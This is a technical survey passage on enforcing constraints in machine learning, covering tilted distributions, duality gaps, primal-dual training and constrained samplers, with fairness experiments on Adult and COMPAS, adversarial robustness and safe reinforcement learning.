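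When there are many constraints, the multipliers show which ones matter. Chamon and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the returns of seven stocks and required each stock's mean return to be 20% higher. The multipliers for Tesla, Apple and Berkshire Hathaway were near zero, which means their higher returns followed from the other constraints. When they constrained only Nvidia and Eli Lilly, they got essentially the same distribution for all seven stocks.

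### Roots in Bayesian statistics

Tilting is older than its use for fairness, and Bayes' rule is an example of it. The posterior, which is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled, is the $\mu$ that minimises the KL divergence (relative entropy) from the prior minus the average log-likelihood of the data under $\mu$. *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* (Zhu, Chen and Xing, 2012) presents Bayes' rule in this form and, citing work by Williams from 1980, describes it as a special case of a principle of minimum information, under which, roughly, beliefs should change only as far as new information requires. A constraint on an expected value is another piece of information, and it contributes another factor, $e^{-\lambda g}$.

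Zhu and colleagues proved that the solution has this tilted form for a broad class of requirements on expected values, including soft ones that a distribution may violate for a penalty. They argue that such requirements can be more flexible than a prior. Experts often find it hard to express what they know as a distribution over thousands of parameters, and some constrained posteriors do not correspond to any choice of prior and likelihood. They also warn that the constrained posterior may be inconsistent, meaning it may not settle on the right model as data accumulate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their problem is the same, and they contributed a set of samplers for it.

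### One threshold, applied both ways

If the reference is a standard Gaussian, $N(0,1)$, and the average must be at least 1, then $g(x) = -x$ and $\epsilon = -1$ in the notation above. The tilted density is proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{\lambda x}$, which is a Gaussian with mean $\lambda$ and variance 1. The average reaches 1 at $\lambda = 1$, so the solution is $N(1,1)$, and its divergence from the reference is $\lambda^2/2 = 0.5$. Because this distribution is symmetric about 1, half of its draws are still below 1.

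If every draw must be at least 1, the closest distribution is the reference with everything below 1 cut off and the rest scaled up. A draw from $N(0,1)$ exceeds 1 with a probability of 15.9%, so the remaining density grows by a factor of 6.3, and the divergence is $\ln 6.3 \approx 1.84$. The mean is about 1.53, well above the 1 that the average constraint required. For any per-draw constraint that the reference satisfies with positive probability, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that probability. For example, the divergence is about 0.01 if 99% of a chatbot's replies are already safe and the rest are excluded, and about 13.8 if only one model in a million is fair enough to keep.

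Limits on the share of violating draws lie between these two extremes. Let $g$ be 1 for a draw below 1 and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the share of draws below 1. In the reference this share is 84%. Lowering it gives:

| Largest permitted share below 1 | Multiplier | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.67 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 3.87 | 1.35 |
| 1% | 6.26 | 1.77 |
| 0.1% | 8.58 | 1.83 |
| 0% | infinite | 1.84 |

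Zhu and colleagues derived the general form of the bottom row, showing that a truncated distribution is a tilted one with an infinite multiplier. Reducing the share of draws that violate the requirement from 1% to zero adds only 0.07 to the divergence, but no finite multiplier can achieve it.

In a related approach, Chamon and colleagues measure how far each draw lies outside the permitted region, counting any draw inside it as zero, and require the average to be at most zero. Because this violation is never negative, the average can be zero only if practically every draw complies. Liu and colleagues' dose requirement works the same way. But no distribution can have an average violation below zero, so these requirements fail the strictness condition for strong duality, and we should expect a sampler with finite multipliers to produce some draws that violate them. When Chamon and colleagues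 sampled a Gaussian restricted to values between 1 and 3, 2% of their draws fell outside that range.

Requiring an exact equality in every draw causes a different problem. *Sampling in Constrained Domains with Orthogonal-Space Variational Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Liu and Tong, 2022) considers requirements such as a fairness gap of exactly zero in every sampled model. Under a continuous posterior, the probability of drawing such a model is zero, so the KL divergence is no longer defined and there is no closest distribution. For the standard Gaussian, the smallest possible divergence is 3.03 if every draw must be within 0.1 of 1, 5.33 if within 0.01, and 7.63 if within 0.001, and it grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks.

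Zhang and colleagues therefore aim for the reference distribution conditional on $g = 0$. Multiplying the reference density by $e^{-g^2/(2\eta)}$, renormalising, and letting $\eta$ shrink to zero gives this distribution. The result depends on how $g$ is written, because the density along the surface $g = 0$ is divided by the steepness of $g$. For example, requiring the difference between the two approval rates to be zero permits the same models as requiring their ratio minus one to be zero, but the ratio version gives more weight to models with high approval rates because the ratio changes more slowly there.

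### Four kinds of constraint

Chamon and colleagues sort sampling methods by what they constrain and how strictly:

| | Soft constraint | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Each sample | none listed | Langevin methods with projections, mirror maps or barriers |
| The distribution | Langevin sampling with a penalty | primal-dual Langevin sampling |

Projections move a stray draw back to the permitted region, mirror maps change the coordinates, and barriers repel draws from the edge.

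The word "hard" can confuse readers. In the bottom row, it means that the distribution must meet the average limit, even though many of its draws may violate that limit. Zhang and colleagues use "hard-constrained" for a condition on every sample, and they object to average constraints because these cannot guarantee that each sample complies. Someone reading about a method with hard constraints therefore still has to check what the constraints apply to.

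The soft and hard entries in the bottom row of the table are also less distinct than they appear. If the penalty is a multiple of $g$ and its weight equals the right multiplier, the penalised sampler and the primal-dual sampler target the same distribution. The penalised sampler uses a weight fixed in advance, whereas the primal-dual sampler adjusts the weight until the average meets the level.

### Random answers and the case against fixed penalties

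No fixed weight solved the previous section's problem of minimising $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$. Suppose that $\epsilon = 0.6$ and that $x$ may now be chosen at random, with the limit applying only to the average sine. The best single value of $x$ has a cosine of 0.8. Choosing $x = \pi/2$ with a probability of 60% and $x = 0$ otherwise gives an average sine of 0.6 and an average cosine of 0.4, which is half the loss. No random choice can do better, because $\sin x + \cos x$ is at least 1 for every $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. But in 60% of the draws the sine is 1, well above the limit of 0.6.

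Randomising between the two endpoints replaces the bulge in the trade-off curve with a straight line. A weight of 1 matches the line's slope, so all mixtures of the endpoints tie at that weight, and the weight alone still does not single out the 60–40 split. The KL problem has no such ties, because the divergence is strictly convex and each multiplier has exactly one minimiser. Ramirez and colleagues likewise note that, in ordinary convex problems, the right weight singles out the constrained solution if the loss is strictly convex.

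If a requirement only has to hold on average across samples from a distribution, and a finite multiplier exists, using that multiplier as a fixed weight gives exactly the right distribution, even when the model is a neural network. The objection that there may be no suitable weight therefore doesn't apply here.

The weight $\lambda$ is still unknown. Tong (2022), in *Sampling with constraints*, compares the problem to the chicken and the egg, because checking whether a weight meets the level requires samples from the tilted distribution, and drawing those samples requires the weight. One can try a weight, sample, measure the average and try again, which Tong says is feasible but takes a lot of computation. The search should be more predictable than tuning a penalty in deep learning. As $\lambda$ grows, the average of $g$ falls at a rate equal to the variance of $g$ under the tilted distribution,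 a relation that appears in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro, 2026). The average therefore falls smoothly and never rises, so bisection would find any level that a finite $\lambda$ can reach. By contrast, the share of active network weights in the ResNet18 experiments barely moved and then dropped abruptly. This advantage depends on a sampler that draws accurately from each tilted distribution, which is hard to guarantee for a large network.

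A fixed weight also does not keep the average gap at a set level. In the two-model example, a weight of 0.137 gives an average gap of 6 points. If more data arrive and the posterior for A rises from 75% to 90%, the same weight gives A a probability of 75%, and the average gap rises to 8 points, so the distribution no longer meets the requirement. Holding the gap at 6 would take a weight of 0.275.

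Whether a random answer is acceptable depends on whether the same person experiences many draws. Hadou and colleagues study wireless networks, where interference may make it impossible to give every user the required data rate at once. Alternating between power settings lets each user average the required rate over time. An average constraint suits this problem because each user's periods below the required rate are offset by periods above it. A loan applicant usually gets only one decision, and if it is unfair, a fair decision for the next applicant does not compensate them.

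Hadou and colleagues also offer some evidence on how much correcting each draw separately lowers performance. In a simulated network with 200 users, their average-constraint method reached a mean rate of 2.80 and met 95.5% of the requirements. A method that projects each draw onto the constraints reached 2.59 and met 91.9%. They attribute the lower rate to the stricter per-draw condition. That is plausible, but the two methods also generate samples differently, and a method that enforced the limit in every draw would not have missed more requirements. They give the same explanation for the lower rate of the primal-dual Langevin sampler, but Chamon and colleagues designed that sampler for average constraints, so something else must contribute to its lower rate.

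### Unfair models that cancel out

Averages are especially risky for quantities that can be positive or negative, because opposite values cancel out. Suppose that half of the models in a posterior approve men at a rate 20 percentage points higher than women, and the other half do the reverse. The signed gap is +20 points for half of the draws and −20 for the rest, so its average is zero. The distribution therefore meets a requirement of zero average gap, even though none of its models is fair.

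Some published formulations allow this cancellation. Tong's slides write the fairness requirement as an upper limit on the average signed covariance, which also places no restriction on models that favour the group coded as 0. The parity constraint of Chamon and colleagues limits only each gender's approval probability averaged over all sampled models. If half of the population is male, the distribution in the example passes, because both genders have the same average. As evidence that their constraint worked, they note that the distributions of men's and women's approval rates across draws overlap substantially, but these distributions would be identical in the example, where each group has the high rate in half of the draws. Detecting cancellation requires computing the gap within each draw. Such an extreme split is unlikely in their experiment, because the posterior of a logistic regression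 with a Gaussian prior has only one peak, but a neural network's posterior may have several.

Squaring the gap before averaging prevents gaps in opposite directions from cancelling. In the example, the squared gap is 400 in both halves, so the average is also 400. Liu and colleagues square the covariance within each model, which also prevents cancellation, but the level still has to be tight enough to exclude the example. If half the population is men, a gap of 20 points in either direction gives a squared covariance of 0.0025. Of the four levels they tried, 0.0001 and 0.001 exclude the example, while 0.005 and 0.01 permit it.

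A constraint on the average squared gap is still a constraint on an average, and Liu and colleagues state that theirs applies to the population of models, not to individual ones. But it limits how common bad draws can be. If the average squared gap is at most 25, its value when every model has a gap of 5 points, then at most 25/400, or about 6%, of the models can have a gap of 20 points or more. A limit on the signed average gives no such bound, because positive and negative gaps can cancel. A limit on the average of any score that cannot go below zero gives a similar bound. One example is the 0-or-1 score for unsafe chatbot replies, where a safe reply cannot cancel an unsafe one.

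The version a developer needs depends on what they deploy. If a bank draws one model and uses it for a year, the signed constraint gives no protection. In the example, the model is certain to have a 20-point gap, and only the direction of the gap is random. A squared constraint makes large gaps rare, but only a per-draw constraint rules them out.

In the example, men and women have the same chance of approval if the bank draws a new model for every applicant. However, two identical applicants can get different answers because the bank drew different models for them, and some people would still object to that.

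The bank could also average the predicted probabilities of many sampled models and use the result as a single predictor. The signed constraint is right for this use, because the combined predictor's gap in average probability is exactly the average of the individual models' gaps, which is zero in the example. A squared constraint would be stricter and would push the distribution further from the posterior than necessary.

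This holds for probabilities but not for the decisions based on them. Suppose the combined predictor gives every man a probability of 30%, half of the women 60%, and the other women 0%. Both groups average 30%, so the gap is zero. If the bank approves everyone above 50%, it approves half of the women and none of the men.

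## Enforcing constraints by optimisation

For a probability distribution, a suitable multiplier usually gives exactly the constrained answer, because a mixture of two distributions has an average gap between theirs. Training, however, must return a single set of parameters, and averaging the weights of two neural networks need not average their accuracy or fairness. A method that uses multipliers can therefore miss the best feasible model. Chamon and colleagues bounded this error for convex losses in their 2020 paper on the empirical duality gap. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) extended the bound to quantities such as approval rates, which jump when a single decision changes.

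### The problem and its empirical dual

Let $f(\theta)$ be the average loss over the whole population that the model will serve, and $g_i(\theta)$ the population average of the $i$-th constrained quantity. The problem a developer wants to solve is

$$P^* = \min_\theta f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(\theta) \le \epsilon_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m .$$

The averages can run over different groups. One constraint might cover only women, and another only images that an attacker has altered. Nobody can compute any of them exactly, because most of the population is not in the data. If $\hat f$ and $\hat g_i$ are the averages over the available examples, the empirical dual problem is

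$$\hat D^* = \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_\theta \Big[\hat f(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\hat g_i(\theta) - \epsilon_i\big)\Big].$$

The inner minimisation is ordinary training with fixed penalty weights. The outer maximisation adjusts those weights to make the resulting minimum as high as possible. The empirical duality gap is the difference between $P^*$ and $\hat D^*$.

The lender example from the section on penalties shows how a duality gap arises. The lender has three models. A has an error rate of 10% and an approval gap of 10 points, B has 16% and 5 points, and C has 20% and no gap. If the limit is 5 points, B is the best feasible model, so $P^* = 16$. The penalised values are $10 + 5\lambda$ for A, 16 for B and $20 - 5\lambda$ for C. The smallest of the three is highest at $\lambda = 1$, where A and C tie at 15. So the dual value is 15, the duality gap is 1 percentage point, and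 minimising the penalised value at the best multiplier gives A or C, not B.

### What the bound depends on

Chamon and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the draw of the data,

$$|P^* - \hat D^*| \le (1+\Delta)\,(M\nu + \zeta).$$

The number $\nu$ measures how limited the model class is. For any weighted average of the predictions of models in the class, some single model in the class matches it to within $\nu$ on average. A network with 1,000 hidden units will usually have a smaller $\nu$ than one with 10. The constant $M$ converts differences in predictions into differences in loss.

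The term $\zeta$ is the largest error from using a sample in place of the population. For a model class of fixed complexity, it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The error in each constraint depends on the number of examples used to estimate that constraint. If a dataset has 10,000 people and only 100 of them belong to a protected group, the error in that group's constraint is about ten times the error in the overall loss.

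$\Delta$ is the largest sum of the multipliers at the optimum, and it measures how sensitive the loss is to the constraints. If $M\nu = 0.01$ and $\zeta = 0.02$, the error bound is 0.03 when the multipliers are all zero and 0.09 when they sum to 2. Their sum cannot exceed the largest possible loss divided by the margin by which some model can satisfy every constraint. For losses between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.1 limits $\Delta$ to 10 and the error to 0.33. A margin of 0.01 gives an error bound of 3.03, which is useless because no loss exceeds 1.

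A richer class of models reduces $\nu$ but usually increases $\zeta$, because there are more ways to fit the sample by chance. Chamon and colleagues therefore recommend looser constraints as well as simpler models when data are scarce.

They also construct an example without a margin, in which two candidate models have population losses of 1/16 and 1/8. Both meet the constraints, but the better one only just does. In almost every sample, however large, random error makes it appear to violate a constraint, so a developer who solves the constrained problem on the data picks the worse model. The dual's value is also close to 1/8 instead of 1/16 in about half of the samples. The theorem does not cover this example because neither candidate has any margin on the first constraint.

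### Why non-convex losses are allowed

In the lender's case, the duality gap exists because there are only three models. Suppose the lender could apply A's decisions to half of the population and C's to the other half, with men, women, high earners and low earners each split evenly between the halves. The combined rule would be a single deterministic classifier with an error rate of 15% and an approval gap of 5 points. Its error rate would be lower than B's and equal to the dual value.

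Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees that such a division exists for any finite number of rates at once, provided that no single combination of features has positive probability. If every classifier built by this splicing is available, the achievable combinations of loss and constraint values form a convex set, even when the individual losses are not convex. The trade-off curve is then convex and the duality gap is zero. A real model class cannot contain every spliced classifier, but a rich one can approximate them closely, and the term $M\nu$ accounts for the difference.

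Chamon and colleagues proved this for classification but needed an extra continuity condition for regression, where the model predicts a number. In *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning*, Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis (2023) treat both cases together under weaker assumptions. They say they also fix technical issues in the earlier proof, so their paper is the safer reference for the zero-gap result. Their result covers constraints on overall averages and on the worst outcomes, such as the average loss among the worst-served 5% of people.

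The datasets in the fairness experiments do not exactly satisfy the continuity condition. In Adult, ages are whole numbers and occupations are categories, so two people can have identical features, and no rule based on those features can treat them differently. If each combination of features is rare, the resulting error is probably small, but the theorem does not quantify it.

### The training algorithm

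The dual problem is easier to solve than it looks. For a fixed model, the penalised loss is a straight line in the multipliers, and the minimum of many straight lines is a concave function. The outer search therefore has no misleading local peaks, even when the model is a neural network. Chamon and colleagues use the multiplier update from the section on penalties, but they train the model almost to the minimum between updates:

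1. Set every multiplier to zero.
2. Train the model on $\hat f + \sum_i \lambda_i(\hat g_i - \epsilon_i)$ until it is close to the minimum.
3. Update each multiplier with step size $\eta$, using the violation measured on the training data.
4. Return to step 2 with the new multipliers.

The theory's most optimistic assumption is that training in step 2 gets within a known distance of the best possible model, which nobody can verify for a large network. Chamon and colleagues point to evidence that gradient descent finds good solutions in practice, and argue that a constrained problem is then no harder than a series of unconstrained ones. Training to near the minimum in every round takes a lot of computation, so in their experiments they updated the multipliers after every epoch (one pass through the data). Their convergence guarantee does not hold for this shortcut.

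Constraints on approval rates need one more change, because a count of yes-or-no decisions has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. In step 2, Chamon and colleagues replace the count with a smooth curve, $1/(1+e^{-8(p-0.5)})$ for a predicted probability $p$. A prediction of 0.6 then counts as 0.69 of a positive decision and one of 0.4 as 0.31. In step 3 they use the real counts, so the multipliers depend on the original requirement. The approximation causes little error if few predictions are close to the threshold.

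### Results on fairness and robustness

On the Adult dataset, Chamon and colleagues trained a network with 256 hidden units so that switching a person's recorded gender would barely change the prediction. Without the constraint, the network was about 83% accurate and gave the same answer for both genders in about 96% of test cases. The constraint raised that share to 99.7% and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The constraint's multiplier settled near 0.65.

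However, this is a weak test of fairness. A model trained without the gender column would score 100% on it but could still approve men and women at very different rates. The experiment does show that the algorithm can reach a stated level with almost no loss of accuracy.

A second experiment, by Chamon and colleagues, limits rates directly. It uses COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They required a logistic regression to predict reoffending in each racial group at a rate at most 1 percentage point above the overall rate. The percentages of people recorded or predicted as reoffending were:

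| | Recorded in the data | Predicted, unconstrained | Predicted, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 45.5 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| African-American | 52.3 | 52.2 | about 40 |
| Caucasian | 39.1 | 24.1 | 39.8 |

The unconstrained model was 68.5% accurate, and the constraint left accuracy essentially unchanged. On test data, the African-American rate was 1.5 points above the average across races, so the model came close to the required level but apparently did not meet it.

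The constraint changed which errors the model made for each group. The unconstrained model missed many Caucasian reoffenders, while the constrained one missed more African-American reoffenders and flagged far more Caucasians. It did so by using race explicitly. Being African-American raised the predicted odds of reoffending by almost 30% in the unconstrained model and lowered them by 40% in the constrained one. Chamon and colleagues defend the adjustment by arguing that the records come from arrests and probably overstate the difference between groups. A reader who trusts the records more would see the adjustment as a new distortion.

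Their third experiment tests the robustness of a ResNet18 image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. An ordinary network classified 85.4% of the test images correctly, but fewer than 15% after an attacker altered each pixel by at most 1% of its range. The usual defence, training on altered images, made the network up to four times as accurate under attack but less accurate on clean images. Chamon and colleagues instead minimised the loss on clean images while limiting the loss on altered ones. Their networks were much more robust than the ordinary one and more accurate on clean images than those trained only on altered images.

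In one run, the multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. A developer who used the final value as a fixed penalty weight would have barely penalised violations early in training, when the penalty mattered most. Chamon and colleagues also took a constrained network and continued training it on clean images alone. It lost some robustness but stayed more robust than a network trained on clean images from a random start. The temporarily high penalty had evidently moved the network to a better region of parameter space. Searches over constant weights aren't designed to do this. The result is a stronger argument for adjusting the weight during training than the toy problems of Ramirez and colleagues.

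However, the constrained runs took two to five times as many epochs as training on altered images, a much larger overhead than the few per cent that Ramirez and colleagues measured. Chamon and colleagues also chose the constraint levels by trial and error to get the robustness they wanted, so in this case stating a level did not remove the need for tuning.

The fairness tests are also less demanding than the 2025 benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues. The tests use logistic regressions and shallow networks on tables with a few dozen columns.

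### When the multiplier settles and the model does not

The bound on the duality gap applies to the optimal loss and does not guarantee that the model from the last round of training meets the constraints. Suppose the lender chooses among its three models with a step size of 0.03, picking the best model for the current multiplier in every round. While $\lambda$ is below 1, the best model is A, whose gap exceeds the limit by 5 points, so each round adds 0.15 to $\lambda$. After seven rounds $\lambda$ reaches 1.05 and C becomes the best model. C is 5 points below the limit, so $\lambda$ drops to 0.90, A becomes the best model again, and the two alternate indefinitely. A smaller step size keeps $\lambda$ closer to 1, but the models still alternate. If training stops on A, the lender deploys a model with twice the permitted gap.

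Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, observed the same behaviour in a fairness problem with several constraints. After accuracy had settled, each constraint but one was violated in 30% to 45% of the iterations, and at least one was violated in 85% of them. A developer who stopped training at one of these iterations would therefore rarely have a model that met every constraint.

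The classical remedy is to keep the model from every round and draw one at random for each prediction. It works because a multiplier is a running total of violations. Each round adds at least $\eta$ times the current violation, so after $T$ rounds

$$\text{average violation} \le \frac{\lambda_T}{\eta\, T} .$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average violation approaches zero or falls below it. In the lender's case, after 1,000 rounds the average gap is at most $1.05/(0.03 \times 1000) = 0.035$ points above the limit. Chamon and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for sampling error, and show that the average loss is also near the optimum.

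The constraint then applies only to the average over a set of models, half of which may violate it badly. The developer also has to store every model, which Elenter and colleagues consider impractical for almost any modern application. They add that choosing among the models at random makes decisions harder to explain.

### When a single model is enough

In practice, developers usually keep the last model and often find that it works. Elenter and colleagues set out to explain this. They compare the trained model with an ideal solution chosen from a much larger space of functions. Assume that the losses are convex in the predictions, though not necessarily in the network's weights, and that the main loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. Then every model that minimises the penalised loss at the optimal multipliers satisfies, for each constraint,

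$$|g_i(\theta) - g_i(\text{ideal})| \le K\sqrt{\nu} .$$

Here $K$ grows with the multipliers, the number of constraints and how badly conditioned the problem is. Since the ideal solution is feasible, a rich model can violate the constraints only slightly. But because of the square root, halving the permitted violation takes a fourfold improvement in $\nu$.

Strong convexity rules out ties like the one between A and C. With squared loss and a true answer of 1, predictions of 0.2 and 0.6 have losses of 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while the prediction halfway between them, 0.4, has a loss of 0.36. Two different predictors therefore cannot both be optimal in the ideal problem, because the one halfway between them would be better. A network that can represent the halfway predictor is therefore unlikely to jump between extremes.

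They tested this on COMPAS with a two-layer network whose predictions had to stay nearly the same when someone's recorded gender or race changed. The unconstrained network was slightly more accurate but more sensitive to these attributes. The last constrained model and one drawn at random from the training sequence were about equally accurate and violated the constraints to a similar degree. This is compatible with violations in 85% of iterations if most of them are small.

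Elenter and colleagues also varied the richness of the model, and the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as richness increased. They controlled richness by compressing the inputs with a random linear map, which makes the evidence less direct. Such a map can mix gender and race into the other inputs, which would make it harder for a small model to ignore gender and race even if it were optimised perfectly.

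More seriously, the theorem does not cover constraints based on counts of decisions, such as limits on approval rates, because these are not convex in the predictions. It also does not account for sampling error, and its convergence result applies to the round with the highest dual value, which may not be the last.

Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, address the non-convex case. A zero duality gap requires a class of functions that contains every spliced rule, but a class that large cannot be learned from a finite sample. Earlier work used one limited class for both purposes, so the term $M\nu$ remains however much data one collects. Rahimi and colleagues instead define the problem over a very large class of kernel predictors, which combine weighted similarities to known examples, and train within a limited part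 of it that expands as data arrive. For example, if the permitted size of the predictor grows like $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of examples per dataset, the sampling error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ and the error in the optimal value goes to zero as $n$ grows.

Feasibility is harder, and Rahimi and colleagues identify a quantity that determines whether one model is enough, which they call the closure-realisation gap. In the lender's case, A and C both minimise the penalised loss at $\lambda = 1$, with violations of +5 and −5 points. The optimal multiplier guarantees only that some average of these violations is zero. The gap is the distance from that average to the violation of the nearest actual minimiser, which here is 5 points. Rahimi and colleagues show that the gap is zero whenever the dual function is smooth at its peak, but the lender's dual function has a sharp corner there, where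 the lines for A and C cross.

If the gap is zero and the trained predictors approach true solutions as the sample grows, enough data lead to a single predictor that is nearly feasible and nearly optimal, even with non-convex losses. How much data is enough depends on the population, and Rahimi and colleagues prove that no single sample size suffices for every population when classes are this large. Their guarantee is for kernel predictors, so it does not directly cover the neural networks that most people train with the dual method.

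### Games and reductions

Other optimisation methods allow a mixture of classifiers from the start. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) turns fair classification into a series of ordinary classification problems, so that a developer can use any existing type of classifier. The method optimises over probability distributions on classifiers. Both the error rate and the constraints are averages under such a distribution, so the problem is a linear program (a linear objective with linear constraints) and has no duality gap. For the lender, the optimum is an even mixture of A and C, with an error rate of 15%. The method requires each person's protected attribute during training and handles one definition of fairness at a time.

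*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) describes the problem as a game. One player chooses the model to make the penalised loss small, and the other chooses the multipliers to make it large. In a non-convex problem, there may be no pair of choices at which neither player would gain by switching, as when the lender keeps switching between A and C. A stable outcome then requires at least one player to randomise among several choices, as in rock-paper-scissors.

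Their main innovation deals with counts that have no useful gradient. The model player uses smooth approximations of the constraints, while the multiplier player uses the real ones. Because the players' objectives are no longer exact opposites, the proof needs a stronger guarantee than ordinary learning provides, namely that the multiplier player could not have done better by consistently replacing one of its choices with another. The dual algorithm above also uses smooth curves in training and real counts for the multipliers, but its update is simpler.

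Cotter and colleagues also prove that the mixture never needs more than $m+1$ models, where $m$ is the number of constraints. The probabilities solve a linear program in which they must satisfy the $m$ constraints and sum to one, and such a program has an optimal solution with at most as many nonzero probabilities as conditions. Two models are therefore enough for one limit on the approval gap, and five are enough for the four group constraints in the COMPAS experiment. Five models are practical to store, unlike the 1,000 that would result from keeping one per round.

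### Turning a mixture into one classifier

When the problem is convex in the parameters, averaging the parameters of all the models gives a single model that is at least as good. Averaging has no general justification for neural networks, but the models can be spliced instead. The lender could use a hash function to turn the details of each application into a fixed number between 0 and 1, then apply A if the number is below 0.5 and C otherwise. The same application would then always get the same answer. If the number is unrelated to gender and income, the error rate and the approval gap stay close to those of the random mixture.

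Rahimi and colleagues describe splicing as a deterministic counterpart of a finite mixture. It is subject to the same continuity condition, so it works badly if many people submit identical details. It also keeps much of the arbitrariness, because two applicants who differ only in an irrelevant digit can get different models.

A richer model class may make the mixture unnecessary. If the lender could train a fourth model with an error rate of 14% and a gap of 5 points, that model would beat every combination of A and C, and optimisation with a multiplier of 1 would select it.

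### Safe reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a sequence of actions and collects rewards, and a policy is its rule for choosing actions. A safety constraint might limit how often, on average, a robot enters a dangerous area. Randomness is less of a problem here because policies are often random anyway. As with mixtures of classifiers, the duality gap over stochastic policies is zero if some policy meets the constraints with a margin. Rahimi and colleagues point out that the published proof uses the same kind of argument as the one for classifiers.

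Even when the duality gap is zero, there may be no fixed weighting of rewards that guarantees the required behaviour. Suppose a robot must spend at least 40% of its time in each of two rooms, and earns a reward of $w_1$ for every minute in the first and $w_2$ for every minute in the second. If $w_1$ is larger, the best policy is to stay in the first room, and if $w_2$ is larger, to stay in the second. If they are equal, every policy earns the same, including one that never visits the second room.

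Updating the multipliers while the robot is working solves the task. The weight of a neglected room grows until the robot moves there, and then the weight of the other room starts to grow. This alternation meets the requirement because the same robot goes through all the rounds, whereas in classification it spoils the last model. If the developer freezes the weights at their final values, the robot will stay in one room.

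## Enforcing average constraints by sampling

A sampler avoids the ties that left the robot in one room, because each multiplier $\lambda$ gives exactly one tilted distribution. The right multiplier is unknown at the start, so three methods published between 2021 and 2026 adjust it while the sampler runs. They differ mainly in how they estimate the constraint violation.

### Many particles, one multiplier

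Liu and colleagues run $n$ Langevin chains in parallel. Each chain moves one particle, a complete set of parameters $\theta^i$, and all the particles share one multiplier:

$$\theta^i \leftarrow \theta^i - \gamma\big(\nabla f(\theta^i) + \lambda \nabla g(\theta^i)\big) + \sqrt{2\gamma}\,\beta^i, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g(\theta^i) - \epsilon\Big)\Big).$$

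The reference is $\pi \propto e^{-f}$, and $\beta^i$ is fresh Gaussian noise. This is the primal-dual update from the section on penalties, except that it adds noise to the parameters and uses the particles' average violation instead of one model's. It avoids a complete sampling run for every candidate weight.

They also give a version based on Stein variational gradient descent, which uses no noise. Each particle moves along an average of all the particles' gradients, with nearer particles weighted more heavily, and a repulsive term keeps the particles from collapsing onto one point.

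The primal-dual version has a weakness that shows up in the simplest example. Take the standard Gaussian whose average must be at least 1, where the right multiplier is 1. Suppose there are very many particles and very small steps, and let $\rho = \eta/\gamma$ be the speed of the multiplier relative to the particles. The particles' mean $m$ and the multiplier then follow

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \lambda - m, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \rho\,(1 - m).$$

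If both start at zero and $\rho = 1$, the mean overshoots to about 1.16 before it settles. With $\rho = 0.1$ it doesn't overshoot, but it takes about 28 units of time, or 2,800 steps at $\gamma = 0.01$, to come within 5% of the target. In a real problem, nobody knows the best ratio in advance. Liu and colleagues searched over seven multiplier step sizes from 0.001 to 1,000 in their experiments.

### Computing the multiplier from the particles

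Their second method, which they call constraint-controlled, does not accumulate the multiplier. It calculates a new one at every step. Under the Langevin update, the average of $g$ over the particles changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\nabla f\cdot\nabla g + \Delta g\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla g\|^2\big],$$

where $\Delta g$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $g$, an effect of the noise. The developer chooses a rate $\alpha$ at which the violation $v = \mathbb{E}[g] - \epsilon$ should shrink. Setting the expression above equal to $-\alpha v$ and solving for the multiplier gives

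$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\alpha v + \mathbb{E}\big[-\nabla f\cdot\nabla g + \Delta g\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla g\|^2\big]}\right).$$

In the Gaussian example this is $\lambda = m + \alpha(1-m)$, so the mean obeys $dm/dt = \alpha(1-m)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the mean comes within 5% of the target after 3 units of time and never overshoots.

Liu and colleagues prove that this holds generally in continuous time, with the violation after time $t$ at most $e^{-\alpha t}$ times the initial violation. Once the particles meet the constraint, they continue to meet it, and their KL divergence from the reference then never increases. If the target also satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition under which the influence of a Langevin process's starting distribution decays exponentially, the particles' distribution converges exponentially to the constrained optimum. The primal-dual version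 has a similar guarantee but requires more assumptions, including that the multiplier changes slowly enough.

The proofs assume infinitely many particles. With 50 particles and $\alpha = 1$, the particles' mean in the Gaussian example keeps fluctuating around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.14. The method also fails when $g$ is flat at every particle, because the denominator is then zero and no multiplier can reduce the violation. The second derivatives in $\Delta g$ take a lot of computation for a large neural network, but the Stein version needs only first derivatives of $g$.

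Liu and colleagues compared the methods on several tasks. In one, a Bayesian logistic regression for loan applications had to reject any unemployed applicant with the lowest credit rank and approve any applicant with the highest rank and more than 15 years of employment. In another, the prediction of a Bayesian neural network on COMPAS had to be monotonic in certain features, so that raising one of them would never lower the prediction. They also trained Bayesian networks on Adult under the squared-covariance limit. The constraint-controlled samplers generally enforced the requirements more strictly than the primal-dual ones, and on Adult they did so in fewer iterations. The Adult networks were about 84% accurate on test data.

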